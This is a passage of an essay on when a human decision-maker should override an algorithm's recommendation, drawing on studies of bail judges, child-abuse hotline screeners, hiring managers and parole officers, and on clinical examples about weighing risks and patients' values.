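Bail decisions add a further difficulty. Only when a judge releases a defendant before trial does the court learn whether he comes back and whether the police arrest him again. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the judge's decisions select which cases get an outcome, or "label". It makes an algorithm's record hard to establish, since the algorithm would have recommended releasing some of the people the judge jailed, and nobody knows what they would have done.

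The missing cases can determine whether following an algorithm would lead to fewer offences or more. Suppose an algorithm would jail 100 defendants whom the judges released, and release 100 whom the judges jailed. Court files show that 40 of the first 100 committed new offences, which jailing them would have prevented. There is no such record for the second 100, because they were in jail. If 20 of them would have offended, following the algorithm would have led to 20 fewer offences with the same number of people in jail. If 50 would have offended, it would have led to 10 more.

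The obvious way to fill in the missing outcomes is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants who look the same on paper. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that this can favor the algorithm, because a judge sees things that the data leave out, such as a gang tattoo or signs of remorse. If she jailed people partly because of what she saw, and she was right to, they were more dangerous than the released defendants they were matched with, and the comparison credits the algorithm for releases that would have gone badly. Researchers studying a sentencing tool in Virginia used roughly this method and acknowledged the limitation. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) holds that every method of filling in the missing outcomes depends on unverifiable assumptions.

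*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem is common well beyond criminal justice. A hospital that admits and treats the 68-year-old will not find out what would have happened to him at home. If he never has a heart attack, the treatment may have prevented one, or he may not have needed it.

### Two bail studies with opposite results

The best-known evidence that an algorithm could beat judges is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained a program on past bail cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7 percent while the number of people in jail stayed the same. In another, the number in jail fell by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. A court could not have both gains in full, because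 they are alternative uses of the same improved predictions. The researchers also found that the program could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes by using differences between judges. Cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Lenient judges therefore released some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, and the outcomes for these defendants were recorded. Even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants. For those cases, the researchers ran the simulation under several assumptions about what the judges might have seen, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe.

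The results also suggest that the judges were too lenient with high-risk people facing a minor charge and too severe with low-risk people facing a serious one. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48 percent. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest defendants.

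These gains are simulated, and "up to" marks the top of a range. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the outcome described as "crime" was primarily failure to appear in court. They report that a later analysis of the same data, with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve, gave a more limited result. Using the algorithm only for decisions in which judges made systematic mistakes was a clear improvement, but whether it should replace them in every case depended on how one weighed the different errors.

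In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (*PNAS*, September 2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues studied the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that a court was already using. It turns nine factors covering age and criminal history into risk scores. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a second formula combined the scores with local policy to recommend either a signature bond, which lets the arrestee go home without paying, or cash bail, which requires a deposit first. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of hearings and decided without it in the rest.

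Random assignment gets around part of the selective-labels problem. Because chance decided which hearings came with a recommendation, the two groups of arrestees should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody can count how many of those people had to post bail unnecessarily, but if judges who see the recommendation release more of them, they must be imposing unnecessary bail on correspondingly fewer. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups, so seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

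Ben-Michael and colleagues also wanted to know how the tool would have done alone, although it never decided a case. Only the disagreements matter for comparing it with the judge, because where the two agree they are both right or both wrong. The researchers' 2024 preprint gives the figures for the 943 cases that the judge decided without the recommendation. In 195, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, so the outcome is on file. In 89, the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge chose cash bail, so nobody knows what those people would have done without it. One can calculate the tool's performance as if all 89 would have offended, and again as if none would have, and the true figure must lie between the two results. The researchers narrowed that range with the cases in which the judge did see the recommendation.

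Used alone, the tool would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. For new offences of any kind, the main focus of the *PNAS* paper, the tool's total error rate was significantly higher than the judge's for non-white arrestees but not clearly higher overall. The judge did better overall only if one unnecessary bail order counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new offence. For violent offences, according to the preprint, the judge did better even if an unnecessary bail order counted only about a third as much as a release followed by a violent offence. The researchers tried weights from a hundredth to a hundred, and the tool was not clearly better at any of them. Llama 3, a general-purpose language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge.

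The tool did worse partly because it was harsher, recommending cash bail in about 36 percent of those 943 cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25 percent. A different local formula could have turned the same risk scores into more lenient recommendations, so the result is stronger evidence against the tool's recommendations than against its scores.

The trial's final results, however, raise doubts about the scores. The *PNAS* analysis used interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40 percent of those enrolled. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported on all of them after a two-year follow-up. Arrestees committed new offences in 28 percent of cases with the recommendation and 27 percent of cases without it, a difference that could be due to chance. People with high and low scores for missing court missed it at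 similar rates. The researchers' best guess is that the tool was poor at telling risky arrestees from safe ones in Dane County.

They also estimated that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5 percent of arrestees. The rest would have offended, or not, whatever the judge decided, so a more accurate prediction would be of little use in their cases. This makes the error rates in the *PNAS* paper harder to interpret, because the paper treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even if that person would have paid the bail and offended anyway.

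The two studies tested different machines, so their results don't contradict each other. Kleinberg and colleagues built a program from past cases and evaluated it on cases of the same kind. Dane County used a simple points score that other places use too. A judge there who deferred to the score because "algorithms predict better than judges" would have been relying on the record of another machine in another court. The evidence from her own county gave her no reason to think the score was more accurate than she was, and the argument about luck would not have applied to her overrides.

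### Questions to ask of a claimed record

A physician on a night shift can't investigate any of this while the patient waits. The hospital has to do it before it installs the system, and tell her where the record stops. These are the questions it should ask:

- Does the record belong to this machine, in the version and with the settings now in use, or to a similar one?
- Where and when did the test cases arise, and how many of them resembled the patients who come here?
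- Whom did the machine beat, by how much, and did those people have the information and the time they would have had at work?
- What did the researchers count as being right, and is that what the clinicians here have to decide?
- For which cases is the outcome missing, and would the machine still come out ahead if the assumptions about those cases were less favourable to it?
- Has anyone compared the machine with people in actual use, or only in a simulation?
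- When the machine is wrong, how often are the clinicians here wrong about the same patient?

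## Second check: whether the person knows something the machine does not

Suppose the hospital can answer all of these questions, and its system is right about nine in ten patients like the 68-year-old. The physician could still be justified in sending him home if she had information about him that the system lacked. Economists call this private information. It might be a remark he made while she was taking his pulse, or a line in an old file that the software never opens.

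### Broken legs

Meehl's exception for rare, decisive facts is named after the broken leg in an example. In the example, a sociologist's formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but she then hears that he broke his leg this morning. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because hardly anyone in the data had one, so it would be silly to stick to its forecast.

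In a 1957 article, Meehl explained why few clinical hunches are as good as this. Anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and a broken leg keeps nearly everyone at home, so the sociologist's prediction doesn't depend on a doubtful theory of the professor's personality. By contrast, a psychiatrist might expect a patient to relapse because he has not come to terms with his father's death. That is hard to check, and the theory linking it to relapse may be false.

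In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust also warned that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula saw too many broken-leg exceptions, so their mistaken corrections outnumbered the good ones.

Merely having more information than the formula doesn't seem to help much. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, point out that in most of the studies in Grove's meta-analysis, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more. The formula never had more information than the clinicians, yet the clinicians rarely did better.

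In a 1943 comparison, college counsellors predicted first-year students' grades using interview notes, several psychological tests and an eight-page form about each student's home life. They also met each student in person. A formula that used only an aptitude test and the student's high-school record was about as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men. If the counsellors' additional facts had often justified departing from the formula, their predictions should have been much more accurate than the formula's.

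A patient's uniqueness can't be a sign that the system is wrong about her, because every patient is unique, including the nine in ten whom the system gets right. A physician may still feel that statistics don't apply to a unique patient. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once, who can choose between a revolver with one loaded chamber out of six and a revolver with five. He would be mad to say that the odds make no difference because he will play only once.

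### How strong a sign has to be

In the earlier table, the physician was right in 7 disagreements and the machine in 27. Those are the odds before she notices anything special about the patient. A sign in favour of her view then changes them as follows:

odds that she is right = (7 ÷ 27) × (how common the sign is when she is right ÷ how common it is when the machine is right)

Statisticians call the second bracket the likelihood ratio. If wrongly discharging a patient and wrongly admitting one were equally bad, she should override once the odds are better than even. That requires a ratio above 27 ÷ 7, or about 3.9.

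To apply the test to invented figures, suppose that among 10,000 patients the clinician would be right in 700 disagreements and the machine in 2,700. If the blood sample the machine relied on carries another patient's name, that is a strong sign in her favor, whereas her feeling certain is a weak one.

| | Wrong name on the sample | Feeling certain |
|---|---|---|
| Present when she is right | 14 of 700 (2%) | 420 of 700 (60%) |
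| Present when the machine is right | 3 of 2,700 (0.11%) | 810 of 2,700 (30%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 18 | 2 |
| Chance that she is right, given the sign | 82% | 34% |
| Change in correct decisions if she always overrides on this sign | +11 | −390 |

In this example, she feels certain twice as often when she is right as when she is wrong, and her certainty raises her chance of being right in a disagreement from 21 to 34 percent. But the machine would still be right in about two thirds of those cases, and overriding it every time would lose 390 correct decisions. This may be one way sensible people come to find too many broken legs. They correctly notice evidence for their view, but don't ask whether it is strong enough to justify overriding the machine.

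A physician who notices the wrong name clearly knows something the machine does not, but the wrong name turns up in only 17 of 3,400 disagreements. A physician who thinks they have an equally good reason to override the machine every week should suspect that some of those reasons are weaker.

Several weak signs can add up. Two independent signs, each with a ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 4, which just passes. But signs are seldom independent. If the patient looks well, and the physician feels certain because he looks well, she is counting one reason twice. A sign also counts for less if the machine has already used it. For example, if the pain eased after an antacid and this is in the notes, a system that reads the notes may have already taken it into account when recommending admission.

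The further ahead the machine is, the stronger the clinician's reason for overriding it has to be. In the invented audit of 1,000 cases described earlier, the model led by two percentage points. When the two disagreed, the model was right 80 times and the clinician 60 times. Any reason with a ratio above 1.33 (80/60) would then justify an override, and even her feeling of certainty would meet that threshold.

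Hardly anyone knows these ratios for their own hunches. But economists and computer scientists have studied what happened when judges, hotline staff, hiring managers and parole officers overrode an algorithm. The results give some idea of how often people have a good enough reason.

### Sixty-two bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), the most careful of these studies, examines nearly 38,000 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18 percent of cases. They detained 12 percent of the people it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining. By law they could consider only whether a defendant would miss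 court or get arrested again, so they were supposed to be weighing the same risks that the algorithm scored.

A lenient judge may override often even if she ranks defendants by risk the same way the algorithm does, because she is willing to release more of them. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 percent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if she had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. If fewer people would then have missed court or been rearrested, her overrides had made the decisions worse.

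Some of those low-scoring people were in jail, so nobody saw what they would have done if released. The court assigned cases almost at random, so the researchers, like Kleinberg and colleagues, could address this by comparing lenient and strict judges. For the group of defendants below each risk score, they plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group. The line usually didn't have to go far beyond the data, because some judges released nearly everyone in the low-scoring groups.

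The judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points, to about 16 percent. An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm. More accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of the same risk more equally.

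The researchers estimate that if the judges had released everyone, 14.7 percent would have missed court or been rearrested, compared with 15.9 percent of the people they actually released. Releasing everyone would have led to more incidents in total, since more people would have been free. But the lower rate implies that the judges did worse than chance, because the people they jailed were on average less risky than the people they released.

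Angelova and colleagues found much the same pattern when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violence. This suggests that the pattern did not arise because judges cared most about violent crime and accepted a few missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Ninety-five percent did worse than a more sophisticated program like the one Kleinberg and colleagues built.

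The figure for the better judges is very uncertain. Ten percent of 62 judges is about six people, and the estimate has a standard error of six percentage points, so the true share could be a fifth or close to zero. The evidence that judges differ in skill, and not just in luck, is stronger. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the first half predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

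### What the better judges used

To find out what made the difference, Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm from the rest, whom they called high-skill. The high-skill group is larger than the 10 percent and probably includes some judges who were no better than the algorithm. The two groups overrode the algorithm equally often, at similar risk scores, and for defendants with similar criminal records.

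The researchers then trained a program to imitate each group's decisions, using only the facts the algorithm had. The two imitations performed almost identically. But the real high-skill judges did better than their imitation, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The most likely explanation is that the groups differed in how they used facts the algorithm left out.

The report on each defendant included some of these facts. Low-skill judges were more likely than the others to detain people who had no telephone number or had an out-of-state address, although neither fact helped much to predict misconduct. They were also more likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose report listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, although these facts did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill judges gave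 less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

The low-skill judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a murder or another serious violent crime while out on bail, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The high-skill judges' release rate didn't measurably change. Across all the judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. A violent crime by someone else is about equally likely to be on a judge's mind whether the algorithm is right or wrong about the next case, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1, even though it may feel like a warning to a judge who has just read the file.

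Some of the high-skill judges' results may come from the conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They were more likely to require pretrial supervision and treatment for drug or alcohol problems, and less likely to set cash bail. If treatment keeps a defendant out of trouble, the judge who ordered it will look like a good predictor even if she couldn't tell whether he was risky.

The study is also limited evidence about what a judge can learn by talking to someone. Judges in this city generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Nearly all the information they had and the algorithm lacked was in writing. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving the useful part of that information to the algorithm, which would leave even the best judges with less private information.

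### A hotline that showed the wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer the child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on county records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool puts a report in the highest-risk group, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated. The county later discovered that a technical fault had entered some of the data as zero, so staff had seen wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores correctly and examined what the staff had done.

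The staff investigated 66 percent of all reports the tool flagged as highest-risk, but only 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake. They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The visits to the families suggest they chose well. Caseworkers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores had been too low, and in 15 percent of the others.

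Like the physician who reads the name on the blood sample, the staff had information the tool lacked. They had heard the call and could look up the correct facts in the county's records. They still went along with more than half of the mistaken high-risk flags, though some of those reports may have deserved an investigation for other reasons.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the hotline staff with a faulty tool, so the staff's success doesn't show that they could beat the tool when it worked. Millar and Kerr had already made an exception for malfunctions, but they also warned that people would find such errors hard to recognise at the time. The staff compensated for many of the tool's errors, apparently without knowing that anything was wrong with the software.

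All of these screeners had learned to do the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether newer staff would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examined whether experience helps people compensate for the fault. It reports that senior screeners persistently chose to investigate more often, which makes them more cautious but doesn't mean they picked the right families.

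Later results on the tool mostly describe the combined effect of the staff and the tool. According to Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, staff decisions follow predicted risk more closely than they did before the tool. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percent. To judge the overrides themselves, one would have to identify the cases where a screener went against a correctly calculated score and find out how those children fared.

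### Hiring managers

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers learned whether an applicant was in the top, middle or bottom group, but they could still hire whomever they liked. The main outcome was how long the new employees stayed. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, puts the gain from using the test at about 15 percent. Hoffman and colleagues also found that, among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to overrule the test more often made worse hires on average.

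Some exceptions may still have been right. For example, a manager may have been right to hire a low scorer because he had worked well in the same shop the previous summer. But if most exceptions had been based on knowledge of that kind, the managers who made more of them should have had better hires. Length of stay isn't everything an employer wants, though, and some managers may have cared about qualities that have little to do with it.

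Among the bail judges, by contrast, there was no clear connection between how often a judge overrode the algorithm and how well she did. A high override rate is therefore a reason to look into someone's decisions, but not enough by itself to conclude that they are bad.

### Parole officers who override in both directions

The evidence from Georgia looks much more favourable to human judgment. A risk score from 1 to 10 assigns each parolee to standard, high or specialised supervision, but the parole officer can choose a different level. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 parolees whose scores were next to a boundary between two levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than the score assigned in 1,254 cases and more lenient supervision in 941.

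After a stricter override, parolees were 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points less likely to be arrested within three years, depending on which other facts the researchers took into account. More lenient overrides made no significant difference. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers' discretion can reduce reoffending, and that officers can sometimes relax supervision without increasing reoffending.

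Lower reoffending after stricter overrides doesn't prove that the officers predicted better than the score, because a stricter override also changes how the parolee is supervised. Suppose an officer moves a man from standard to high supervision because she has seen him with his old friends, and he then stays out of trouble for three years. She may have been right that he was about to reoffend, and the extra visits may have stopped him. Or he may have been fine anyway, in which case the visits wasted her time but his record would be just as clean.

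The officers also didn't choose people at random. Parolees who got stricter supervision than the score recommended had more convictions for violence than those whose officers followed the score. Assamidanov and Powell argue that the officers were picking riskier people, so the true benefit of a stricter override may be larger than it looks. But the same parolees were slightly older and had fewer drug arrests, so one would expect them to have fewer new arrests. Georgia's random assignment of officers to parolees helps rule out differences between officers, but it doesn't make the parolees an officer chose for stricter supervision comparable with those for whom she followed the score.

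The lenient overrides may be the better evidence that officers knew something the algorithm did not. If closer supervision prevents crime, officers who relaxed it without any rise in arrests must have found people who could do without it. If supervision makes little difference, the lenient overrides are no evidence of skill, and the good results of the stricter ones probably reflect whom the officers picked. The study can't establish whether closer supervision prevents crime.

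### How much of this is luck

Millar and Kerr claim that successful overrides of a better machine are always luck. This is close to true for most of the bail judges. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing at random, so there is little reason to credit their judgment when an override turned out well. About another 20 percent did better than chance but worse than the algorithm. They apparently knew something that may have contributed to their successes, but not enough to make overriding worthwhile.

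The claim is false for the small group of judges who beat the algorithm. Their overrides improved the results on average, and they are unlikely to have all been lucky, because their skill persisted from one half of the cases to the other. We can't tell from the study exactly how many such judges there were, but even a few would refute "always".

A judge's average performance doesn't show whether a particular override was justified. If a weaker judge notices that the report describes another man with the same name, she has as good a reason to disregard it as the best judge would. The hotline staff had roughly this kind of reason for their overrides, and nothing suggests they were unusually skilled. Even a very good judge may occasionally override the algorithm because she is tired or dislikes someone.

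Millar and Kerr could accept all this and still reply that even one of the best judges is lucky if she has no reason to think she is one. Whether the objection applies to her depends on what she can find out about herself beforehand.

### Whether a person can know in advance

Angelova and colleagues looked for characteristics that would identify the better judges. Years of experience, gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree and a past career as a prosecutor did not clearly predict who they were. The only clear predictor was a police background, which made a judge about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Judges who used to be police officers therefore have reason to be especially cautious about overriding the algorithm. Other judges can tell almost nothing about their own skill from these characteristics.

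A clinician's feeling that she is exceptional is no better a guide. Grove and Meehl imagine 20 studies with five clinicians in each, in which one or two of the 100 clinicians beat the formula. If a clinician assumes that she would have been one of them, but has no record of her own hits and misses to support this, they call it "professional narcissism".

Counting enough overrides to judge someone's record takes a long time. The bail judges averaged about 600 cases each, and Angelova and colleagues still found the estimates for individual judges generally too imprecise to say reliably how good each one was. A physician would have the same trouble. Suppose 60 percent of her overrides are correct, well above the 50 percent she needs. She would need about 200 overrides with known outcomes to have an 80 percent chance of showing that this wasn't luck. At one override a week, that would take almost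 four years, or longer if she doesn't learn some of the outcomes, as is often the case. The hospital may have replaced the system by then.

Without such a record, the sensible assumption is that she is like most people in her position. If bail judges are any guide, she probably does worse than the machine when she overrides it on her general impression of a case. Even if she is one of the rare people who would do better, she can't know it yet, and Millar and Kerr's argument still has some force against her.

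A physician with no track record can't know how good her judgment is in general, but she can still know that a particular reason for overriding the algorithm is good. A broken leg or a wrong name on a blood sample matters regardless of how skilled the person who noticed it is. So she should ask whether her reason would convince a colleague who had never met her and didn't share her confidence.

If the doctor only has a sense that the 68-year-old doesn't look like a heart patient, that probably doesn't justify overriding the system, and she should admit him. If she finds that the system used another man's blood test, she has good grounds to set its recommendation aside. It still may not be safe to send him home, because his own test may also indicate a heart problem.

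## Third check: whether the disagreement is about facts or about values

The physician can accept the system's estimate of the 68-year-old's risk and still reject its recommendation. Whether that risk is high enough to keep him in hospital depends on how bad a missed heart attack is compared with a needless admission, which no one can determine from a record of correct diagnoses. Millar and Kerr assume that the machine's recommendations reflect the person's goals. If they don't, the machine's better record is a reason to believe its prediction, but not always a reason to follow its recommendation.

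### The action threshold

The action threshold is the probability above which acting is better than not acting. It depends on the cost of a false alarm, which here means treating someone who didn't need it, and the cost of a miss, which means failing to treat someone who did:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose 100 patients each have a 20 percent risk of a serious illness. Treating them all means 80 needless treatments, and treating none means 20 misses. If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, the 20 misses are as bad as 180 needless treatments, so treating everyone is better. The risk threshold for treatment is then 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 percent. If a miss is only three times as bad, the 20 misses are as bad as 60 needless treatments, so treating no one is better, and the threshold is 25 percent.

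Two physicians with these thresholds would disagree only about patients whose risk is between 10 and 25 percent. Better prediction can therefore make their difference in values matter less. If a new test could sort the 100 patients into 20 who were almost certainly ill and 80 who almost certainly weren't, the two physicians would treat the same people.

If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, that also changes how strong a reason the physician needs to override the system. The wrong name on the blood sample gave her an 82 percent chance of being right, which was enough if both mistakes were equally bad. But if wrongly sending someone home is nine times as bad as wrongly admitting him, she needs to be at least 90 percent sure that he is well before she sends him home. If the system thought he was probably well and she wanted to admit him, a 10 percent chance that she was right would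 be enough.

A machine that gives a recommendation instead of a probability already contains a threshold that somebody chose. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* gives the example of a bank whose system is meant to prevent bad loans. The bank may be content to turn away many people who would have repaid. An applicant who hears that the system "assessed" her as a bad risk has mostly learned how cautious the bank is, though she may take the result as a fact about herself.

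### A small clot and a history of bleeding

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a case in which facts and values are harder to separate. A 75-year-old comes to the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. The usual treatment is an anticoagulant, which stops clots from growing but makes bleeding more likely. This patient has chronic kidney disease and has had bleeding in the stomach or bowel before.

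An imaginary system called PE-TER recommends the full dose. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and worried about bleeding after bad experiences with anticoagulants. Up to 30 percent of people with an untreated acute embolism die, but clots in the smallest arteries may not always need treatment, and clinical guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

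Pozzi and colleagues suppose that PE-TER performs about as well as clinicians, so Dr Parker has no reason to defer to it based on its record alone. Even if it predicted better than she did, the two recommendations could reflect any of several disagreements.

Some disagreements would be about facts, such as how likely the clot is to grow untreated, how likely a serious bleed is at each dose given the patient's history, and whether monitoring would catch a worsening clot in time. PE-TER may predict these better than Dr Parker if it has the patient's records. If it has only the scan, her knowledge of the earlier bleeding is private information.

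The rest of the dispute is about how bad a serious bleed is compared with a serious clot. Pozzi and colleagues point out that both recommendations are cautious. The full dose guards against the clot and withholding the drug guards against bleeding, so the aim of avoiding risk doesn't settle which to choose.

Some invented figures show how the facts and the values combine. Suppose that these are the results for 100 patients like this one:

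| | Serious clots | Serious bleeds | Best choice if a clot is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug, close monitoring | 4 | 2 | less bad than a bleed |
| Short course of anticoagulant | 2 | 4 | one to four times as bad as a bleed |
| Full dose | 1 | 8 | more than four times as bad as a bleed |

PE-TER and Dr Parker could start from the same numbers in the table and still recommend different treatments. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr Parker might settle on the short course after seeing the system's recommendation. With these figures, that would be the best choice for anyone who thinks a clot is somewhat worse than a bleed. But the compromise wouldn't be sensible if the short course led to 3 clots and 7 bleeds, because then, whatever the patient's values, one of the other two options would be better.

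A change in the facts can also change the best treatment for someone whose values stay the same. A patient who thinks a clot is five times as bad as a bleed should take the full dose. But if, because of the earlier bleeding, the true figures are 12 bleeds on the full dose and 5 on the short course, the same patient should choose the short course. If Dr Parker recommended it for this reason, she would be correcting the system's facts, and she should be able to point to the entry in the patient's notes.

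The patient's fear needs the same care, because it can count in more than one way. If the patient bled badly on an anticoagulant before, that is evidence of a risk that it may happen again. If the patient dreads bleeding more than most people do, each bleed is worse for them. The fear may also lead the patient to stop taking the tablets, making the full dose less effective than the table suggests. Dr Parker should ask which of these apply before she gives the fear any weight, because otherwise she may count the same worry up to three times.

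The case also complicates the idea of a more accurate machine. Pozzi and colleagues note that accuracy is a suitable measure for a diagnosis, but less so for a treatment recommendation. A scan can show whether there is a clot, but judging whether the full dose was the right treatment requires deciding how bad bleeding is. A record of "correct" recommendations therefore depends on the values of whoever marked them.

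### Whose values count

The patient should decide how to weigh the two dangers, because the patient is the one at risk, and Dr Parker should help by explaining how likely each one is. If she overrides the system because she is more afraid of bleeding than its designers were, she replaces their values with her own, and the decision still doesn't reflect the patient's.

A judge deciding on bail is in a different position, because needless detention harms the defendant, while a mistaken release may harm someone else. Neither of them can set the threshold alone, and the judge has no special right to set it according to her own taste. The Dane County judge overtook the tool at the point where one unnecessary bail order is counted as 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new offence. At that ratio, a court should require cash bail only when the chance of a new offence is above 64 percent.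 The public and its lawmakers should decide whether that is too lenient.

Bjerring and Busch agree that a patient's values can outweigh a superior system's advice. If a system is designed only to eradicate a disease and its recommendation conflicts with what matters most to the patient, physician and patient can look for another treatment. They worry more about patients who can't get an explanation. In patient-centred medicine, physicians should share information and make decisions with their patients. A physician who defers to a system that nobody understands may be unable to do this.

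Bjerring and Busch imagine a patient called Mary, whose physician consults a highly accurate system about her aggressive breast cancer. The system ranks removal of both breasts as by far the most likely treatment to succeed. Mary strongly prefers hormonal treatment, which the system ranks low. Her physician can explain the side effects of each treatment, but not why hormonal treatment ranked so low. They conclude that Mary lacks something she needs to make an informed and rational decision.

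Bjerring and Busch respond to the comparison with unexplained drugs such as lithium by arguing that a physician can at least say who took part in a drug's trials and what happened to them. She may have nothing comparable to say about a system that combines hundreds of facts about a patient. Gerdes is more hopeful, and argues in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation of the model can help provide the kind of explainability that patients and physicians need.

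For Mary's choice, good validation may well be enough. If she knows that 90 of 100 women like her survive after surgery and 60 after hormonal treatment, she can decide whether keeping her breasts is worth the difference, even if nobody can explain the difference. She couldn't decide this knowing only that the system ranks surgery first, because the difference could be 30 women in 100 or just one. So her physician has good reason to demand the probabilities from the system. But the missing explanation isn't evidence that hormonal treatment would work better than the system predicts.

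Bjerring and Busch also raise a problem of trust. A physician may believe that the system's choice is best but expect the patient to refuse it because it came from a machine, and so be tempted to recommend a less effective treatment that the patient will accept. With invented numbers, a treatment that cures 80 percent of those who take it will cure only 40 percent of patients if half refuse it, so a treatment that cures 60 percent and that everyone accepts would cure more people. That might justify offering the second treatment, but not hiding the first, because this patient might have accepted it.

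### Respect for the person judged

Some philosophers go further and hold that a person should make certain decisions even if a machine would make them just as well. Susienka argues this about judges, doctors and others who have duties to the people they decide about. She draws on Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. She thinks that when a court sends someone to prison for life, a human being should understand what this means for that person and take responsibility for it, which she calls "bearing the moral weight". In her view, an AI system can't do this because it has no self-awareness and doesn't share our vulnerability.

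Susienka also objects that a machine judges a person by what happened to other people. "I deserve a judgment about my case," she writes, "not a report about people like me." And she worries that judges who hand over their decisions, and so no longer have to apply a harsh law to a particular defendant, may stop asking whether the law is too harsh.

The best answer to her starts from how people make these decisions in practice. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that welfare offices and criminal courts often deal with people hurriedly. The official may dislike the person, who has to listen while a powerful stranger discusses their failings. Huq thinks an impersonal machine may sometimes do less harm to a person's dignity. The defendants in the five-minute video hearings that Angelova and colleagues studied probably did not feel recognised.

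Huq also denies that only machines generalise. Human judges rely on experience with other people too, and a machine can use facts about the individual. He does accept a narrower version of the complaint, which he explains with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who looks at the screen and someone who knows only that figure may both believe it is blue, but only the first would have believed something else if it had been another colour. Statistical evidence may be good enough for a prediction, but it is a poor basis for punishment. A court that punishes someone on statistics alone would have punished him whether or not he committed the crime, which gives him less reason to obey the law.

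Even if Susienka is right, her argument only supports having a human decide, and that human can still agree with the machine. A physician can study the system's recommendation, conclude that it is right for this patient, tell him so herself and stay to answer his questions. She has then borne the moral weight of the decision without overriding the system. Susienka doubts that this would happen often, because people whose job is to check a machine are under pressure to go along with it. That pressure is a good reason to give them time to think, but it doesn't justify a less accurate decision.

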